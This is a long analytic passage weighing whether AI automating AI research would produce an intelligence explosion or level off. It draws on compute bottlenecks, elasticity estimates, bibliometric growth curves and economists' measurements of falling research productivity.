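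He supports this with a conversation he had in 2001 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed computers improving at the same pace before and after they became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the past trend depended on how fast engineers could think. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while people do the research. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and the whole series would finish after 36 months. He doesn't take the 36 months literally, but he thinks faster researchers should at least improve computers faster than the old trend.

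The disagreement is partly about method. Psychologists have found that people often predict better from the record of similar projects than from the details of their own, which favours a comparison with older fields. In response, Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical pattern may not survive a change in the conditions that produced it. Replacing human researchers with AI is a large change in conditions. But Yudkowsky also objects to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the historical example that suits it, and this objection applies equally to anyone who picks the invention of agriculture or the evolution of human intelligence. He would rather estimate how difficult discoveries are and how capable the researchers are, then use those estimates to work out the curve of progress.

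Chollet's observation that science has always had feedback is a stronger objection. Better chips have run better chip-design software for decades without explosive growth. Chan and colleagues answer that people did most of the work in that loop, so faster tools could speed up only part of it, whereas AI could take over a growing share of every task. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated workforce would grow that much within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains.

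A workforce that grows a hundredfold will also use up the easy ideas much sooner. Yudkowsky himself describes a pessimistic version in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The feedback argument already accounts for this depletion through β. Automation changes how fast researchers work through the available ideas, but it doesn't make those ideas any easier. The history of older fields is therefore a poor guide to the shape of the curve for AI, though it may still give a good estimate of β.

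AI research could also use up its easy ideas faster than the historical data suggest. Forethought points out that past researchers had more computing power every year, so they could look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before. On fixed hardware, those easy ideas would run out, and r could be lower than in the past. Chan and colleagues add that economists have mostly tested these models on fields growing by a few per cent a year. A workforce that grows far faster may spend much of its time waiting, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

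## The case that compute and experiments will limit the speed-up

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips and time no matter how many AI researchers a company can run. The feedback argument leaves out this limit, since AI labour is the only input in it that could run short. Some economists and AI researchers therefore expect something between levelling off and an explosion, in which research speeds up as AI takes over the work it can do, and then moves at the pace of whatever AI labour can't replace.

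### Why speeding up half the work only doubles output

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to finish. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, so the team completes 1.8 times as many projects a year. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes five weeks and output only doubles. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster:

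speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). That limit is 2 if AI can speed up half the work, 10 if it can speed up 90%, and 100 if it can speed up 99%, so speeding up the last few tasks raises the limit most.

The share of work that AI can't do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, and assumes that each 1% improvement in technology cuts the human-only share by a fixed percentage. If that share fell from a half to a tenth, the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 times to 10 times. But the model covers only labour and, by design, leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

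The same arithmetic applies to the algorithms that AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that both use compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them, the total falls until the other process accounts for nearly all of it, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures.

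Charles Jones, who devised the idea production function, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation. Computers do it very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he still accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

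Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises output mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Even so, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti project output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. These figures are for the whole economy, which includes many tasks that are harder to automate than programming, so AI research could speed up much sooner.

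### When labour can replace compute

Amdahl's law assumes that AI can't reduce the slow part of the work. In AI research, though, a team might get by with fewer experiments if it thought harder about each one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

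A common formula combines experimental compute, E, and labour, L, into total research effort, F. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E times L. The table shows how research effort changes if a company starts with one unit of each input and then adds AI labour but no compute.

| Increase in labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 0.9 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
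|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

With σ at 2, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. They are complements when σ is 0.5, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. Any σ below 1 implies a ceiling on effort, but at 0.9 that ceiling is 512 times the starting level, so a bottleneck can still allow a very large speed-up.

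Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and r, the returns to research, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must exceed 2, because labour contributes only half of the growth in effort. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a human staff of constant size could also produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

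If computing power keeps growing, a σ below 1 produces a temporary burst of faster progress. Suppose r is 1, and a company's staff, computing power and algorithmic efficiency have all been tripling every year. Automation then makes labour abundant while computing power keeps tripling. Research effort can eventually grow only as fast as computing power, so efficiency returns to tripling every year. If the ceiling on extra effort is a factor of 2, the burst leaves efficiency at twice the level it would otherwise have reached, which is worth about seven and a half months of progress. If the ceiling is a factor of 512, the gain could be up to about five and a half years.

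### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the amount of compute used for research. They tested how much compute per employee rose as wages increased relative to the price of compute. They assumed that AI did no research in those years, so the estimates are about human researchers.

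In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. The alternative model measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

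The difference comes from how an experiment is priced. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending, as happens when one input can replace another. But frontier models (the largest and most capable of their time) grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

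Neither estimate is convincing. If the baseline model were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. The baseline estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute to use in the alternative model, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant,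 but it may have changed.

Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive in a paper they wrote with Cunningham. The three suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest labour and compute are complements.

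### Limits inside AI companies

Experimental compute is scarce partly because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, described how tight compute was inside AI companies. He argued that most of it goes to fairly predictable improvements for the next model, so companies are unlikely to let AI researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth. He also proposed a test. If a little more research compute could bring extremely rapid progress, companies would put research ahead of serving customers. A falling share of compute for research would therefore be evidence against an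 explosion, although a company short of cash might have to serve customers first anyway.

Lambert also doubted that AI could do the less orderly parts of research, such as examining data, building intuitions and starting a large training run on a hunch. Some of his doubts about AI's abilities look dated after Anthropic's safety project, where Claude agents ran the experiments on a problem people had chosen. But Lambert distinguished between improving a score, which he expected AI to do well, and having the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3.

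Training runs also take calendar time. If each generation of models takes three months to prepare and three months to train, instant preparation would raise the number of generations from two a year to four. Extra AI labour could then raise it further only by shortening the training. Better algorithms can do that, as the 700-fold reduction for GPT-2 shows, but companies have mostly trained larger models instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

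Stopping this growth to save time could also slow algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only a company with enough training compute to use it, so capabilities stagnate when compute stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that help most at large scale because they were building larger models, and they might have looked for other kinds if their hardware had been fixed.

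Data could be another bottleneck. Beren Millidge, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", including better filtering of training text and new material for later stages of training. Lambert agrees that data is central and doubts that AI will easily improve it. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by steadily raising a score. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could help design the practice environments used in later training, which would let it produce some of its own data.

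The supply of chips limits all of this work except gathering data. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Keeping up that pace takes electricity, money and places to build. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy forever.

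### Ways around a shortage of compute

Researchers can often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that experiments kept shrinking relative to frontier models. This would be hardest for ideas that work only at large scale. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough either, because they make frontier models and the small models used in experiments more powerful by the same proportion.

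AI could also waste fewer experiments. Suppose one in ten of the ideas a company tests works. An AI that always picked a good one would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips, but better selection could add nothing beyond that. AI's judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

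At its current growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, computing power would increase 36-fold in three years. Companies could then run far more experiments even if AI labour could not replace any of them, though perhaps not more at frontier scale if frontier models grew just as fast. AI companies' revenue, which can pay for more chips, has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still finance much of their spending. For compute to drive an acceleration, its supply would have to grow at a faster rate each year.

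### More code but few more finished products

Software development shows how much a speed-up can shrink between one stage of work and the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier.

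Together, AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone increased lines of code about 17-fold and commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the releases figure leaves out any effect of the agents that work alone, because they can't publish software directly.

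Demirer and his co-authors attribute the drop to the work people still do to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. In the earlier formula with equal weights, that value would limit the gain from unlimited AI output to 26%. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

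*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

These results support the weak-links argument, but they provide little evidence about whether chips will limit the speed-up. The bottleneck was human, as attention and peer review are in science, and AI could take over more of the reviewing. Counting releases may also miss improvements within each release, since Demirer and his co-authors could infer quality only indirectly. An AI company needs a better model more than it needs more releases, and it can test some improvements automatically. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research.

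### Bottlenecks after the research is done

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus mainly on what happens after AI improves. They consider advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do.

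Kapoor and his co-authors take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They agree that trials are a bottleneck but call this only the starting point. They want to know whether computer simulations or changes to regulation could make testing faster, in which case institutions could relax the limit.

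Kapoor and his co-authors also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Their own evaluations ask AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

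## Do publication counts show that fields saturate?

The case for levelling off rests on the claim that scientific fields have historically grown quickly, slowed down and then flattened. Price extended this claim to science as a whole, forecasting that it would slow down in the leading countries in the decades after 1950. We can now compare his forecast with what happened.

### Science as a whole

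In 2015, Bornmann and Mutz counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in Web of Science, a large database of scholarly literature. Yearly output grew exponentially, by about 3% a year. To look further back, they took the 756 million references in those publications and counted how many pointed to work from each year since 1650. The number rose by 0.5% a year until about 1750, by 2.4% until the 1920s and by 8% until about 2000. Counting references exaggerates growth because researchers cite less of the older work. Between 1980 and 2000, where the two counts overlap, the publication count grew by 3% a year and the reference count by 8%.

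Bornmann and colleagues later combined four databases, the oldest going back to 1665, and estimated how fast the cumulative number of publications grew in each period up to 2018.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The slower growth in publications after 1881 has been linked to two economic depressions and two world wars. A statistician fitting a logistic curve in 1945 would have had more than sixty years of slower growth to support it, but growth then recovered and stayed high for the next seven decades.

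Bornmann and his co-authors also tested Price's hypothesis directly by fitting one logistic curve and one exponential curve to the whole period. The exponential fitted better for all publications together and for the life sciences, while the logistic fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. In all three cases, a chain of exponential segments with different growth rates fitted much better than either curve. But the team did not try a logistic curve on the post-war decades alone, where Price's slowdown should appear.

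World totals are also a weak test of Price's prediction, because he expected developing countries to keep the total rising for a while. British figures are a better test. The cumulative number of British publications grew by 8.65% a year between 1959 and 1983, and by 6.42% a year from then until 2016. Growth slowed at about the time Price expected, but it remained faster than its average since 1780.

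Growth in the world's output may have slowed in the same way. In an essay for the OECD, *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Milojević calculates that output in Web of Science doubled every nine years from the end of the Second World War until the mid-1970s, and every fifteen years since. On a logistic curve, a drop that large in the growth rate would mean that output had already reached at least 40% of its ceiling and had room for little more than one further doubling. By 2020, it had doubled about three more times. The growth rate fell once and then held steady, but on a logistic curve it would have kept falling.

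Most of the growth seems to have come from adding more scientists. Bornmann and his co-authors cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who examined the publication records of more than 40,000 scientists and found that, adjusted for the number of co-authors, scientists were not publishing more often than they had a century earlier. The total number of papers therefore reflects how many scientists there are much more than how many discoveries remain.

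### Individual fields

Science could keep growing even if every field levelled off, as long as new fields replaced old ones. Teli and Dutta (2020), in *Revisiting De Solla Price*, collected 198 studies, published between 1913 and 2018, of how the literature on a subject grows. The studies covered more than 50 subjects and reported 214 growth patterns, of which 35% were exponential, 31% irregular, 15% logistic and 9% linear. About 2% showed a shrinking literature.

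Only the logistic cases, about one in seven, are direct evidence for the S-shape. Teli and Dutta also count the exponential cases as support for Price, because a logistic curve starts out exponentially, but exponential growth so far doesn't show that a field has a ceiling. They also cite an earlier review by Antonio Fernández-Cano and others, which found various growth models and no consistent pattern.

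*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) offers one explanation for the S-shape, using models from epidemiology in which an idea spreads between researchers like a disease. Potential recruits come into contact with researchers who already publish in the field, spend a few years learning, publish for a while, and eventually stop. Growth slows when the field runs out of potential recruits, unless new people keep joining the pool. The limit in this model, as in Price's argument, is a shortage of people, and the model does not estimate how many discoveries are left.

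They fitted the model to the cumulative number of authors in six fields:

- Research on cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) and on prions (the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease) followed an S-shaped curve.
- Cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, gained authors in almost a straight line for more than twenty years.
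- Research on H5N1 bird flu was growing quickly with no sign of saturation.
- Carbon nanotubes and quantum computing were also growing quickly, but the model predicted that both would begin to saturate within about a decade.

The model fits all six fields well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed. The model has nine adjustable numbers for each field and can produce a straight line as well as an S-shape.

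The histories of these fields also suggest that growth can change for reasons other than a shortage of recruits or ideas. Cosmic strings attracted fewer new authors once measurements of the early universe favoured inflation, the rival theory. Quantum computing grew slowly for more than twenty years, then sped up sharply in the 1990s, around the time Peter Shor and Lov Grover discovered algorithms that would run much faster on a quantum computer. Until about 1994, twice as many new authors in a year meant twice as many new papers, but afterwards it meant about 2.6 times as many. A ceiling estimated from the earlier data would have missed this change.

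*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found a more regular pattern in 1.46 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2018. Fields rose to a peak and then declined more slowly than they had risen. (Campani and Vaglio found the reverse in their yearly counts.) One type of curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields analysed. Singh and colleagues chose those 72 from 175, requiring each to have a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still growing, so although the study can describe how fields decline, it can't show how many do.

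It also measures each field's share of all papers on arXiv, which can fall while the field grows. The total was doubling every six years, so in that time a field growing by 8% a year would increase its output by 59%, but its share would shrink by 21%.

Singh and his co-authors also found that papers received the most citations if they appeared while a field was still approaching its peak, even when counting only the first five years of citations. This fits Rescher's view that later work adds less. But a paper in a growing field also has more later papers to cite it, so the finding could partly reflect the field's popularity.

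Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, modify the logistic equation so that the ceiling, K, falls as researchers work through a topic, because fewer experiments remain and grants become harder to win. In the model, a topic's share of physics papers rises quickly and then decays over decades. They fitted a simplified version to 28 topics.

Some topics did not follow this pattern. Superconductivity had a second, much larger wave after physicists discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Silicon research was still gaining share after decades. Attaccalite and Barland found that decay was typical of topics with limited applications, while topics that had become important to industry, such as silicon and lasers, grew at least as fast as physics as a whole. If AI research resembles any of these topics, silicon seems a better match than cosmic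 strings or spin waves.

### Counting concepts instead of papers

*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) measures how wide a range of concepts a field covers, regardless of how many papers it publishes. It takes a batch of article titles containing 10,000 phrases in total, or about 3,000 articles, and counts the different phrases. A phrase is a specific concept of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy". General words such as "study" don't count.

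Since every batch is the same size, a field can't raise its score just by hiring more researchers or splitting one result across several papers. The score therefore shows better than a paper count whether research is still expanding into new areas. It is also sensitive to small changes in a batch's content. When Milojević replaced 1% or 2% of the articles in an astronomy batch with articles from another field, the score changed by more than chance would explain. A spike in the astronomy data for 1963 came from 46 medical articles that the database had filed under the wrong journal.

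She applied the measure to about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The number of papers published each year grew a hundredfold or more, but the range of concepts grew only a few times wider, at a roughly steady rate. The range also did not always follow output. Physics output fell by about 80% during the Second World War, but the range of concepts did not narrow. It widened fastest in the 1970s, when output was flat.

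In the OECD essay, Milojević extended the analysis to all of Web of Science from 1900 to 2020. From 2004 the range of concepts grew more slowly, and in some years not at all, although the number of papers kept rising. Physics, astronomy and biology were still broadening. Computer science was broadening more slowly, engineering and chemistry appeared to have stalled, and medicine had narrowed since about 2009.

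This is some of the best bibliometric evidence for levelling off, but it has several weaknesses. A batch of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so the score could not have risen a hundredfold however many ideas scientists had. The contrast between exponential growth in papers and linear growth in concepts therefore comes partly from the method. The stall after 2004 is harder to explain this way, because Milojević's tests suggest that batches of this size are large enough to show further increases in variety.

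The score can also stay flat while new ideas keep appearing, because Milojević measures each year's batch without regard to which concepts appeared before. If researchers dropped 500 old concepts every year and took up 500 new ones, the score would stay the same while knowledge continued to accumulate.

Team size could also affect the score. In physics and astronomy, papers by teams of ten cover only about 85% of the range that single-author papers do, and in physics the figure drops to 35% for teams of more than a hundred. A shift towards larger teams could therefore narrow the range of titles without any shortage of ideas. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) also criticises the measure for weighting every phrase equally, and proposes giving more weight to fresh and informative concepts.

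Milojević suggests that a decline may come from researchers concentrating on existing problems and methods, which could solve those problems sooner but slow later progress. If so, an extra paper now adds less variety than it used to, which would be a form of diminishing returns rather than saturation.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Even if a field has a ceiling, its early paper counts give very little information about how high that ceiling is. The field in the earlier example started with 1,000 papers, grew by 20% a year at first and had a ceiling of 100,000. After ten years it had reached about 6,950 papers. If its ceiling had been 1,000,000, it would have reached about 7,340, which is less than 6% more.

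In practice the problem is worse, because researchers have to estimate the growth rate from the same data. A field with a much higher ceiling can look like one with a lower ceiling if it grows slightly more slowly. The last column below shows a field with the higher ceiling that starts out growing at 19.4% instead of 20%.

| Year | Ceiling 100,000, growth 20% | Ceiling 1,000,000, growth 20% | Ceiling 1,000,000, growth 19.4% |
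|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,670 | 2,710 | 2,640 |
| 10 | 6,950 | 7,340 | 6,950 |
| 20 | 35,500 | 51,800 | 46,600 |
| 30 | 80,300 | 288,000 | 254,000 |

The fields in the first and last columns differ in size by at most about 1.3% during the first ten years, but by year 30 one is more than three times as large as the other.

Real paper counts are far too imprecise to detect a difference of 1.3%. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study which found that the number of journal articles in Web of Science rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008. Only about half of that increase came from the growth of science, and the rest came from the database covering more journals.

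A fitting program will return a ceiling even when the data cannot support one. The estimate becomes reliable only after growth has clearly slowed, when it is much less useful as a forecast. Attaccalite and Barland concluded that they could not accurately fit topics such as graphene and quantum computing, which were still growing or had only just begun to decline.

### A forecast that AI peaked around 2024

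AI was also still growing when Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, forecast its future with logistic curves. AI research has gone through several booms, separated by periods of disappointment. The paper models each boom as a logistic curve with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed, and adds the curves together. Each new curve represents a theoretical breakthrough that lets growth resume after the previous approach is exhausted.

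Their main data series is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, as compiled by Our World in Data. The best fit has three waves:

| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the end of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

To check the result, they fitted a single logistic curve to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. That curve also put the fastest growth in 2024, and leveled off at about 389,000 papers. They concluded that the current wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough came first, and that a technological singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

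Both series end in 2023, so both estimated midpoints fall just after the last observation. Nearly all the data on the current wave come from before the midpoint, where the ceiling is hardest to estimate. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, when it has reached half its ceiling, so placing the midpoint just after the data ended also placed the ceiling at only two or three times the latest count.

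Jin and his co-authors regard their model's good fit as strong evidence against exponential growth. Their stacked curves fit the total number of systems much better than a single exponential curve does, but no single exponential can reproduce three separate booms. A fairer comparison would have been with a model in which two waves have ended and a third is still growing exponentially.

Jin and his co-authors did test one serious competitor to the stacked logistic curves, the log-periodic power law, which economists and physicists use to describe financial bubbles. In that model, growth gets faster and faster as a critical date approaches. On a standard measure of fit where lower is better, it scored 168.9 for the total number of systems, and the logistic curves scored 168.6. That difference is too small to favour either model, though they imply very different futures. The logistic curves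 did better when the team split the systems into those from universities, companies and collaborations between the two.

Those separate fits also don't match the fit to the total. They put the fastest growth in 2017 for universities, 2021 for collaborations and 2022 for companies. If all three groups were slowing by 2023, their sum should have been slowing too, but the fit to the total puts its fastest growth in 2024. The ceilings for the three groups add up to about 1,250 systems, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,740. Systems outside the three groups might explain some of the gap. Otherwise, the fits contradict one another, as one would expect if the data barely constrain the ceilings.

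The forecast has not held up well so far. On the fitted curve, the number of new AI papers on arXiv barely grows between 2024 and 2025 and dips slightly in 2026, but submissions in arXiv's main AI categories were still rising steeply in 2026. The predicted and actual counts are hard to compare, partly because arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* include papers cross-listed from other subjects. Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed since 2024 either, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic's models.

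Jin and his co-authors could reply that a new wave has begun, since their forecast assumed no fundamental breakthrough. But if any further growth can count as a new wave, we can't use the model to predict whether AI research will level off, only that it will if no new wave follows. They also point to limits on computing hardware and data. They use logistic curves for the number of transistors in a graphics chip and the number of internet users, and expect both to approach saturation after 2035. The number of internet users can't exceed the number of people, but they inferred the ceiling for transistors from a count that was still rising, just as they did for AI papers.

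Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of research as AI systems learn to write papers. EngrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the engineering preprint server posted nearly 1,200 preprints that year, up from about 640 the year before. Its staff attribute the increase partly to greater visibility and partly to a surge of AI-generated spam, which became coherent enough around the middle of 2025 to look real at a casual glance. Such spam could make the number of papers about AI soar even while research slows down. The number could also level off while research speeds up inside AI companies, because they leave much of their best work unpublished.

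## How far research productivity has fallen

Paper counts can't distinguish a field that is running out of discoveries from one that is merely hiring fewer people. Economists can better tell these apart by comparing how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues did this for various industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and found in every case that research effort had risen substantially while its productivity had fallen sharply. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion relies partly on these results.

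### How they measured it

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and it later takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. The benchmark is a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth indefinitely. This corresponds to β = 0 in Jones's idea production function.

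The measure of technology depends on the subject. For chips, for example, it is transistor density, and for crops it is yield. For the whole economy it is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for.

Research effort is harder to count, because the data often cover spending but not staff. In a draft of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide research spending by the average earnings of people with at least four years of college. If an industry spends $10 billion and these graduates earn an average of $100,000, it counts as having 100,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. They see an advantage in using spending, because when an industry expands by hiring less talented people at lower pay, its number of effective researchers grows by less than its headcount.

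### Moore's law worked through

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year, compounded continuously. The best-known figure from Bloom and his co-authors is that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while this growth rate held steady. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their conclusion, dates the rise to between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period.

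| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density (1971 = 1) | 1 | about 3 million |
| Growth rate of density | 35% | 35% |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth rate divided by researchers | 35% | 1.9% |

The last row is research productivity, which fell by nearly 7% a year and so halved about every ten years.

These figures also give a value for β. If λ is 1, the staff needed to hold the growth rate steady rises in proportion to A^β. Density rose 3 million-fold and the staff 18-fold, so β is ln 18 / ln 3,000,000, or about 0.19. Each doubling of density therefore needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 staff, the same equation implies that chips in 2014 would have been about 1,100 times as dense as in 1971, instead of 3 million times, and density would still have been growing at about 9% a year.

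The 18-fold figure depends heavily on how one measures research effort. Bloom and colleagues put the increase at more than 75-fold in their 2017 draft. They used the same 35% growth in density in both versions, so the difference comes from the estimate of effort. With the higher figure, β would still be low, at about 0.29.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

According to Asterisk's summary, yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from breast cancer and from all cancers together. It also fell in more than 85% of the publicly traded companies they sampled, by an average of 12% a year. They consider the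 company data poorer than the case studies, but include them because the few industries chosen for the case studies might not be representative.

Research productivity for the whole economy fell 48-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, because research effort rose 23-fold while the growth rate roughly halved. If these declines only reflected individual technologies running down while growth moved to new ones, as from steam to electricity to semiconductors, productivity for the whole economy should have held up.

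The economy-wide figure could overstate the fall in research productivity. A growing economy makes more products, so the total number of researchers could rise while the number working on each product stays the same. The case studies rule this out for the products they cover, because research effort rose within each line of research.

The table converts these records into β and r, the quantities that matter for automated research. With λ at 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology, and r, the returns to research, is 1/β. For the whole economy, the table uses a β of about 3 from *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, a blog post that criticises the paper.

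| | Growth of technology per year | Growth of research effort per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% | 6.7% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Crops | 1.5% | 4.5–7.9% | 3.0–5.3 | 0.19–0.33 |
| US economy | about 1.4% | 4.3% | about 3 | about 0.33 |

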